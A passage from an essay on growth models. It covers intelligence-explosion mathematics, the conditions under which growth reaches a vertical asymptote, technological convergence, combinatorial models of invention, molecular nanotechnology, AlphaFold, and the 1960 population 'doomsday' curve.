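Now let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and let AI do all the research. With a fixed stock of computers, twice the efficiency means twice the labour, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting gives growth with

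$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

Returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is the number of times the technology doubles when research input doubles. Since $p = 1 + \beta(r-1)$, the model has a vertical asymptote exactly when $r$ is above 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, for instance, $r$ and $p$ are both 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$ for illustration, so $r$ and $p$ are both about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the last, and if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 19 months in total. Estimates of $r$ are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1.

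Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion. The software provides more and more research labour from the same computers, but the equation does not include how intelligent that labour is. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. People easily miss this because all faster-than-exponential growth under the equation $dA/dt = kA^p$ has an asymptote. Growth at the rate $A \log A$ does not. Starting from $A = 2$, with time in suitable units, the first doubling takes 0.69, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.22. The doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to converge, so $A$ is still finite at any finite time. A million doublings take 13.8 units. The resulting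 curve is a double exponential, whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Such a rate could arise if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord finds this plausible but admits that it falls within only a narrow range in these equations, since a little duplicated work or a slight increase in the difficulty of new ideas would push growth out of that range.

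Kurzweil prefers double exponential growth to a true singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he shows that any power above 1 leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date, but he rejects this result because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He chooses the $A \log A$ form instead, arguing that a network is worth more to each user as it grows, and says that the historical data on computing fit a double exponential.

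His argument from finite resources counts almost as much against his own curve, the double exponential. The function $e^{e^t}$ passes $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, at about $t = 5.2$, while an ordinary exponential, $e^t$, does so at about $t = 184$. Finite resources therefore give no reason to prefer a double exponential to a hyperbola for the years before either one fails.

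### The time each round takes

Improvement is continuous in all these equations, and Ord's main contribution is to drop that assumption. A new AI model contributes nothing to research until its developers finish training it, which can take months. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The sound gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time it takes to travel between them.

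Suppose each round of improvement adds $A^2$ to the current level $A$, starting from 1. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. If a round takes six months, the system reaches 10 trillion after three years, growing faster than any exponential. But the continuous equation with the same feedback, $dA/dt = A^2$ with $t$ measured in rounds, reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise system has only doubled.

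A loop with a fixed generation time (the time one round takes) can never reach a vertical asymptote, whatever the choice of $f$, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous equation in which research depends on the software that existed a fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, removes the asymptote. With a delay of three months and their illustrative value of $r$, the logarithm of $A$ still doubles about every 6.4 months.

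What if the rounds get shorter without limit? Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that $A$ has a vertical asymptote if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

He calls the requirement on $T_n$ the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the requirement on $\Delta A_n$ the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and if boundlessness fails, $A$ stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before a fixed date, and $A$ grows past every finite level by then.

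Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If round $n$ takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, growth is extremely fast, but the rounds add up to infinite time, so there is no asymptote. If round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, there is an asymptote after about 101 years. The second loop also shows that a process can meet the theorem's conditions and still be physically unrealistic. To raise $A$ by just 100, it has to run about $10^{43}$ times, and by then each round has to finish in far less time than light takes to cross an atom.

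Shrinking doubling times are therefore poor evidence of an approaching asymptote. Even with a fixed generation time, the doubling time can fall towards zero if each generation brings a larger multiple than the last. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the third. If the pattern continues, $A$ grows as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

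### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds, but he expects these rewrites to stop yielding improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. He expects AI to speed up all three processes, but each has steps that take some minimum time. He does not estimate that minimum. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

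The level of the floor on doubling time matters a great deal in Solomonoff's example. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. At the end of the fourth year, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Speed then grows 4,096-fold every year, without a mathematical singularity. With a floor of one year, the doubling time would fall from two years to one and stay there.

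Ord describes the likely course of such an explosion in phases. At first people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time nears its minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each round still improves capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off. This course breaks the earlier trend but has no vertical asymptote. Ord adds that even a simple speed-up, with no change in the curve's shape, could be dangerous. AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

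### When infinity is harmless

Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. People who dismiss a vertical asymptote as physically impossible are usually thinking of speed, energy or output, rather than measures such as the average time between errors. Suppose a system makes eight errors per thousand hours of work in one year, then six, four, two and none in the years after. The average time between errors rises from 125 hours to 167, 250 and 500, then becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of work, because the calculation divides by the number of errors.

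Ord says that the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR, is somewhat like this. It is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or do original work.

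Whether growth counts as super-exponential also depends on the scale. Researchers often rate chess programs by Elo score, which is a logarithm of the odds of winning. Linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds, and neither description is more correct. An asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

### Telling the curves apart

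Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, one an exponential, and one a hyperbola with $p = 1.1$, which reaches its vertical asymptote after 100 years.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 20 | 7.36 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
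| 50 | 130 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 75 | 646 | 1,808 | 1.05 million |
| 90 | 891 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 957 | 22,026 | Infinite |

After ten years all three curves have almost tripled, and the highest is only 6 per cent above the lowest. A measurement error of that size would hide the difference. By then the hyperbola is growing at 11.1 per cent a year and the others at about 10 per cent, because the term that will eventually make each curve distinctive is still small. An observer with ten years of data that fit an exponential very well could not tell whether the quantity will level off below 1,000 or go to infinity.

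Li and colleagues ask how much data an ideal observer would need to distinguish steady exponential growth from an intelligence explosion. In their model, improvements, which they call ideas, arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate under steady exponential growth, whereas in an intelligence explosion each idea makes later ones arrive faster. The observer sees every idea and knows the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer must decide which process is under way, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

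The number of ideas needed is roughly

$$n \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3},$$

where $\ell$ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. An acceleration one-eighth as strong therefore takes about four times as many ideas to detect. The table uses the illustrative value $r = 1.39$ and a starting growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months. The numbers of ideas are exact, and the last column gives the average time left before the model's explosion date.

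| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average wait (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent more | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent more | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can recognize the explosion with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements. But if progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until capability is 512 times its starting level, when less than two months remain on average.

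These figures are best cases, because real observers see papers and product releases rather than every effective idea, and they know neither the starting rate nor the strength of the acceleration. Li and colleagues expect that not knowing the starting rate would alone require about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough. But real observers might also have information that the model leaves out, such as the generation time that Ord wants companies to report.

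Chance also affects the date. If each idea doubles capability, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, but the middle 90 per cent of cases run from 9.7 to 31.9 months. Uncertainty about $r$ matters more. Li and colleagues try a range of values in which $r$ has a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. Of the cases with $r$ above 1, half explode within about 17 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. Values of $r$ only just above 1 cause the long waits and make the average waiting time infinite, even though every one of these cases eventually explodes. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts of AI.

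### How far a model can fit before it fails

Ord is not sure that anyone working on hyperbolic growth models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, which no real population can do. Defenders of these models claim only that the curve may describe a stretch of history better than an exponential does and explain why growth is speeding up. Exponential models of animal populations are useful in the same way, although every population eventually runs short of food or space.

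A hyperbola can cover an enormous range of capability in a short time. In the table of three curves, the hyperbola rises 10-billion-fold in its first 90 years, so a model that failed ten years before its asymptote would still have described that entire increase. Showing that the curve's final stretch is impossible therefore does not refute the model's account of the growth before it.

The equations also don't show where growth will stop. Ord lists possible ceilings, including the limits of intelligence itself, the best possible chips and algorithms, a shortage of training data, and a flaw in the AI that started the process. Which ceiling growth reaches first greatly affects the final level of capability but has little effect on the date. On a smooth hyperbola with $p = 2$ that starts four years from its asymptote, capability reaches ten times its initial level about five months before the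 asymptote and a million times its initial level about two minutes before. A forecaster who had the curve right but expected growth to stop at the higher level, when it actually stopped at the lower one, would get the date wrong by less than five months but overestimate the machines' capability by a factor of 100,000.

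## Whether converging technologies speed each other up

A trend in one field is more likely to last if other fields keep supplying it with new tools. Supporters of technological convergence hope this will happen on a large scale. The report that popularized the idea, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), grew out of a US government workshop in December 2001. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, wanted to join nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. One contributor imagined that cognitive scientists would think of something, nanotechnologists would build it, biologists would put it to use and computer scientists would control it. Each specialist in that chain has to assume that the others can deliver, and Nordmann worried about experts taking one another's claims on trust in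 this way.

### Promises for 2022

Roco and Bainbridge listed twenty benefits that convergence could bring within ten to twenty years, so by 2022 at the latest. They expected fast connections between brains and machines to transform factory work, control cars and ensure military superiority. But by 2022 only a few dozen people had long-term implants of this kind, and they were patients in medical studies.

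They also expected people to gain control over the genetics of humans, animals and crops, and to reach a widespread consensus on the ethics. The genetic prediction held up fairly well. In 2012 biochemists turned a defence that bacteria use against viruses into CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In late 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease. But no consensus on the ethics followed. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. CRISPR is also a doubtful example of convergence, since it came mostly from the study of bacteria and owed little to nanotechnology.

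A third promise, wearable sensors and computers that would tell people about their health and surroundings, largely came true. Many people now own a watch that measures their pulse, although it doesn't warn them about chemical pollutants, which the editors had hoped wearables would do. Electronics companies were already making the necessary parts smaller and cheaper for phones, whereas a brain interface needed surgery and a much better understanding of the brain. Three promises out of twenty are too few to give a success rate, but the difference between wearables and brain interfaces fits Nordmann's argument about slow steps.

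The European Commission set up its own 25-member expert group to consider the same technologies. Nordmann (2004) wrote up its conclusions in *Converging Technologies*. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge "that enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". In the group's examples, nanotechnology gives biologists finer probes and sensors, biology gives nanotechnologists ways to recognize cells and carry molecules to them, and computers let both model processes too complicated to work out by hand.

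The common goal mentioned at the end of the definition is the main reason the group disagreed with the idea that acceleration is automatic. The group thought fields converge because people choose a problem, such as treating obesity, and bring together the specialists needed to solve it. Without a chosen goal, they may not converge. The group also shared Nordmann's doubt that engineers could treat thought and meaning as purely physical problems, and it expected new technologies to spread only as fast as societies accepted them.

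Nordmann illustrated the limits with a science fiction story in which companies sell brain implants that give people instant access to databases. The implants don't work at all for 5 per cent of buyers, another 5 per cent soon lose access, and a few go mad. But the product fails because a wristband that answers spoken questions reached the shops several years earlier and did everything the implant could do. The percentages are invented, but voice-controlled watches did arrive before any such implant. The story also shows that progress in one field doesn't always speed up another, because it can remove the reason to finish a competing project.

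The group was nonetheless certain that the technologies would shape daily life in Europe, and it imagined a computerized "talking head" that would treat simple depression by listening and replying. Researchers at Dartmouth College gave that idea some support in 2025, when they reported a randomized trial in which people with depression who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a project on convergence, people came to see the group's approach as the official European one.

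Neither report measured whether progress in one of the four fields had sped up another. The European group found it extremely difficult even to count the researchers, patents and projects involved. We have to turn to economic theory for a reason to expect acceleration.

### Pairs of ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. With $A$ ideas, the number of possible pairs is

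$$\frac{A(A-1)}{2},$$

so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 1,000 ideas give 499,500. A hundred times as many ideas give about 11,000 times as many pairs. This is a strong argument for convergence, since an advance in one field creates a new pairing with everything known in the others. Not every pair leads anywhere. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the model, explains, a pair becomes a new idea only if people spend enough on research and get lucky.

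Suppose researchers start with 10 ideas, test every untried pair in each round, and find that one pair in ten yields a new idea. After successive rounds, the stock of ideas is about 14, 20, 29, 49, 130, 845 and 36,000. It grows by around 40 per cent in each of the first three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. In the seventh round it multiplies by 42, but that round requires about 350,000 tests, compared with 45 in the first.

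Weitzman's main point is that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to test possible ideas and turn them into usable ones. Once there are more possible pairs of ideas than anyone can test, having still more pairs doesn't speed up growth. If the researchers in the example can test only 100 pairs a round, they then find 10 new ideas a round, and the stock of ideas grows in a straight line. If their capacity grows by 3 per cent a year, so does the yearly number of new ideas.

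### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a model in which things can combine in groups of any size:

$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \sum_{k=2}^{M_t} s_k\binom{M_t}{k} - \mu M_t.$$

Here $M_t$ is the number of things at step $t$, and $\mu$ is the share that disappears at each step. The symbol in tall brackets counts the ways to choose $k$ things out of $M_t$, and $s_k$ is the fraction of those combinations that succeed. If nothing disappears and every combination succeeds, two things become 3 after one step, then 7, 127, and about $10^{38}$ in the following steps.

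Growth is so fast because a new thing can take the place of an old one in any combination. If combinations of all sizes are equally likely to succeed, each addition at least doubles the number of possibilities, so the next addition takes at most half as long. As with Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times, a continuous version of the equation therefore has a vertical asymptote, though the version with fixed steps does not.

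Making combination harder only delays the explosion. Cortês and colleagues tried a version in which each extra component makes success 1,000 times less likely. Starting from two things, the explosion took 1,392 steps, compared with 5 without that penalty. Losing old things also only delays the explosion, unless the losses are large enough to prevent it. With a success rate of 1 per cent and two things at the start, the explosion takes 85 steps if nothing disappears and 686 if things disappear at just under 0.5 per cent a step. Above that rate, everything eventually disappears.

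In another version, people also improve single things without combining them. The number of things then grows by a very steady 1 per cent a step for about 200 steps. Once there are around 17 things, combinations become the main source of new ones and the number explodes. The steady phase gives almost no warning of this, so if technology worked this way, a long record of steady growth would not be a reason to rule out an explosion.

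According to *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), the equation roughly fits the history of technology over the past 2.5 million years. That is weak support, because any curve that stays almost flat for a long time and then shoots up would fit roughly as well. The predicted date of the explosion is also extremely sensitive to what counts as a thing. In the simplest version, starting with 20 things instead of 10 makes the explosion come about 1,000 times sooner. Someone who counts a bicycle as one invention will get a very different date from someone who counts the frame, chain and wheels separately, unless they choose different success rates to compensate.

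A more basic problem is that the equation leaves out inventors. It assumes that combinations happen at a fixed rate however many there are, without anyone having to test them. This may be reasonable for molecules in a warm pond, which collide without help, but it is hard to defend for medicines or engines. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but they leave it for later work. Ageing could also matter, as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) refers to models in which it prevents the explosion in some cases.

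### Most recipes are bad

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones starts from the same huge number of combinations but gets only exponential growth. He compares ideas to recipes. A cook who can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients has $2^N$ possible recipes. When another economist, Paul Romer, presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

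In Jones's model, each recipe has a random productivity and people use only the best one they have found. Suppose the chance that a recipe's productivity is above $x$ is $e^{-\theta x}$, so that very good recipes are very rare. After people have tried $K$ recipes, the best should be near the level that only one recipe in $K$ exceeds. That gives

$$Z \approx \frac{\ln K}{\theta}.$$

Doubling the number of recipes therefore adds a fixed amount to the best productivity, $Z$, instead of doubling it. If $K = 2^N$, productivity rises in proportion to $N$. In the table, $\theta = 1$.

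| Ingredients | Possible pairs | Possible recipes | Productivity of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 190 | About 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 780 | About 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

Going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by a million but only doubles productivity. If the number of ingredients grows at 2 per cent a year, so does productivity in the long run.

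The three models differ in their assumptions about testing and the value of each success. In the adjacent-possible equation, a fixed share of all combinations succeeds without anyone having to test them. Weitzman also assumes that combinations are abundant, but people must pay to test them. Charles Jones assumes that people can evaluate every recipe their ingredients make possible, but that beating the best one so far gets ever harder.

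Jones's assumption about testing is generous, since trying all the recipes that 40 ingredients allow would take about 35,000 years at one recipe a second. He notes that if the number of recipes tried grew only exponentially, productivity would rise in a straight line and its percentage growth would fall toward zero. Growth would therefore slow if testing were limited and good recipes were rare. Growth would be faster than in his model if outstanding recipes were more common. If their frequency fell off as a power of $x$ (a Pareto distribution), the same rapid increase in the number of recipes would produce double exponential growth, though still no asymptote.

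There is some evidence for Jones's model. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, which draws ideas from a Pareto distribution, a constant yearly number of valuable new ideas is enough for exponential growth. In Jones's model, that number has to rise exponentially because each new idea brings a smaller proportional gain. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. Researchers may also be patenting and publishing more because their employers reward it, so the counts are an imperfect measure of valuable ideas. The counts help distinguish between two models that were both built to produce exponential growth, so they provide little evidence about whether growth could explode.

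Economists sometimes rule out explosive growth by assumption. Charles Jones mentions a 2019 model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which the benefit of extra combinations eventually falls to zero, an assumption they made to prevent explosive growth. That may be realistic, but a model built this way can't count as evidence that growth won't explode. In Jones's own model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of human researchers does. If machines evaluated the combinations instead, and better technology made those machines faster or more numerous, the number of ingredients would no longer be tied to population.

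### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), by Hyejin Youn, Deborah Strumsky, Luis Bettencourt and José Lobo, uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to check how often inventors combine technologies. The patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. The researchers treated each code as a building block and each set of codes as a combination. They could then see when each code first appeared and whether an earlier patent had used the same combination.

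They found that new codes were appearing much more slowly, while new combinations kept coming. The ratio of patents that made new combinations to patents that refined old ones stayed about the same. Inventors have therefore relied more and more on rearranging existing technologies, and the supply of possible arrangements is practically endless.

This supports the idea that invention is combination, but it fits poorly with the simplest adjacent-possible equation. The number of possible combinations grew enormously over those two centuries. If a fixed share of them had succeeded, the number of new combinations should have grown as fast. Instead, it grew roughly in step with the number of patents, as we would expect if inventors' effort were the limit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because patents leave out many inventions and the patent office decides what gets its own code. The study also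 counts combinations without measuring how useful they are.

Jones cites another patent study, by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, with somewhat different results. It found that the share of US patents based on a new combination rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. The studies may disagree because they define a combination differently. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas also found that more than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Old ideas evidently stay useful in new inventions for a very long time, which helps the case for convergence. But neither study shows that combining fields makes them advance faster.

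### Building machines atom by atom

The most ambitious form of convergence depends on molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed tiny factories with rigid, diamond-like parts that would place molecules exactly where a design required. Such a factory could make many products, including another factory. Kurzweil relies on machines of this kind for the robots he expects to repair our bodies from inside. If they can't exist, much of the singularity he predicts would have to happen some other way, although an intelligence explosion on ordinary computers would be unaffected.

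The most careful objections come from the British physicist Richard Jones, whose essay *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008) appeared in the same special report as Nordmann's. He accepts that molecular machines are possible, because living cells are full of them. But the machinery of cells suits its scale, where water behaves like a thick liquid, surfaces stick together and heat keeps everything shaking. Proteins are soft, and they use the shaking and stickiness to fold up and move. Drexler's machines are shrunken versions of ordinary engineering and would have to overcome these same conditions.

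Take the shaking. The tip of a tool that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k_s$ moves about by a typical distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k_BT}{k_s}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The tool could probably place an atom correctly. With a stiffness of 0.1, the tip wanders by 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between atoms, and would often miss. Drexler's answer to the shaking is therefore to build everything very stiff, and as physics it is a good answer. It does mean that engineers need stiff machines of atomic precision before they can make any.

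Richard Jones raises other difficulties. A very small part has a large share of its atoms on the surface, where they may rearrange themselves, so the part might not keep its designed shape. With so much surface in contact, friction could waste a lot of energy. The machines would also need a perfectly clean interior, yet a medical robot would have to work in blood and let some molecules in while keeping all others out.

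Supporters have a reply to each objection. Hydrogen atoms can cap a diamond surface and keep it stable. Friction need not be large, since Dutch physicists in 2004 measured almost none between layers of graphite when their atoms didn't line up. Drexler designed rotors to pick out wanted molecules one at a time. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations for a set of nine molecular tools that would build diamond and more of the same tools. Japanese researchers had already used the tip of a microscope in 2003 to remove and replace single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone.

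These replies show that Drexler's proposal breaks no known law of physics, but moving one atom is far from running a factory. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and it recommended experiments. More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, no laboratory has reported a working factory of this kind. Richard Jones's doubts about how to build one have held up better than the optimism, though he has not proved that it is impossible.

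Researchers have made much more progress with soft molecules. Drexler suggested in a 1981 paper that people could begin by designing proteins and use them to build better tools. Protein design was very hard for decades, partly because nobody could reliably predict a new protein's shape, but AI has made both tasks easier.

### AI and the shapes of proteins

AI is now the main example for people who believe in convergence, since one set of methods can help chemists, biologists and engineers. The clearest measured case is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it took part in a blind test on proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a typical error of about 0.1 nanometres along the protein's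 backbone, compared with 0.28 nanometres for the next best method.

Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes or hours. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had deposited roughly 190,000 structures in the main public archive over the previous five decades. The number of available shapes rose about a thousandfold in two years, although many of the predictions are less certain than a good experiment. This counts as a trend break in one step of one science, but it depended on slow experimental work because AlphaFold learned from the structures in that archive.

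Medicines work by attaching to proteins, and the next step, predicting exactly how the two fit together, has not sped up nearly as much. Masha Karelina, Joseph Noh and Ron Dror (2023) tested whether AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes helped standard software do this for a large family of drug targets. The software did not do significantly better with AlphaFold's shapes than with those from older modelling methods, and it did much worse than with shapes measured in experiments. Small errors around the place where a drug attaches can spoil the prediction even if the protein as a whole looks right. Newer systems predict the protein and the drug together, so this obstacle may not last.

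Trials in people are harder to speed up. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose drug targets and design molecules, says it took about 18 months to get from a new target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It announced the candidate in February 2021. The first results on whether the drug helped patients, from a trial of 71 people, appeared in a journal more than four years later, in June 2025. The highest dose seemed to benefit patients' lungs, but the trial was too small to be conclusive, and larger trials take longer.

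In Weitzman's terms, AI has so far increased the supply of promising combinations more than the capacity to test them. That could change in fields where computers can also do the testing, as they can for much of mathematics and software. But a lung drug still has to be tested in patients, and in Insilico's trial each patient took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks.

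## Long-run records of population, output and invention

If people's capacity to think of and test ideas limits growth, as Weitzman argued, then growth depends partly on the number of people. World population is also one of the few quantities for which historians have estimates going back thousands of years. It grew faster and faster for much of that time, and in 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated when it would become infinite if the trend continued.

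### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their numbers level off. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at producing food and avoiding hazards. The researchers therefore supposed that the growth rate rises with the size of the population, $N$:

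$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1+1/k}.$$

The growth exponent is above 1 for any positive $k$, so this equation always has a vertical asymptote, and fitting it to the data could only determine the asymptote's date.

They found 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, and the curve that fitted best was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, naming the exact day was probably a joke.

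The calculation was serious. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also extended the curve backwards, which gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The day has now passed, and researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, 2026). The table compares the formula's results with historians' and statisticians' current population estimates, mostly taken from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

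| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula predicted population well for a generation after 1960. According to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), it beat the usual demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The curve overtook it at about that time.

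But growth had stopped accelerating thirty years earlier. The formula's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.6 per cent for 1963. The actual rate peaked that year at 2.3 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and then fell. By the mid-1970s it was below the formula's rate, but population was so far above the formula's curve that the curve took another twenty years to reach it. Anyone who compared only the totals would have seen a good fit long after the break in the trend was visible in the growth rate.

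Even if the asymptote is moved to the latest date within the margin of error, the middle of 2032, and the other constants are unchanged, the forecast for 2020 is almost 15 billion people, nearly twice the real number.

### How smaller families broke the curve

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." In the same article, the demographer Dean Spears explains that population had grown quickly because better food, sanitation and medicine helped more children survive, not because people were having many more of them.

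Population growth could not keep accelerating, as a simple example shows. Suppose each couple has six children and two survive to become parents. The population stays the same size. If medicine improves until five survive, each generation is two and a half times as large as the last. Even perfect medicine could raise that only to three. Once parents can expect their children to live, they choose to have two, and growth stops. Demographers call this shift from many births and deaths to few of both the demographic transition. It produces a burst of growth that looks like the start of a hyperbola.

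Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Contraception, women's education and paid work, and the move from farms to cities contributed to the decline. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat" to control population by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Some governments, notably those of China and India, forced people to have fewer children, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway.

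People chose to have smaller families before the world ran out of food or space, but a biological limit would have stopped the curve soon afterwards. The formula requires world population to grow by 4 per cent a year from about 2002, and few countries have ever sustained that rate through births alone.

World population may soon be falling. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only 9 billion in 2056, and think fertility may already have dropped below the level needed to replace each generation, as reported in Red Star News' *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

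This is a good counterexample to the argument that a quantity will keep accelerating because it has done so for two thousand years, but it is a less good analogy for technology. Many parents are content with two children, while there is no obvious number of computers or ideas at which people would stop wanting more.

### Kremer's loop from people to ideas

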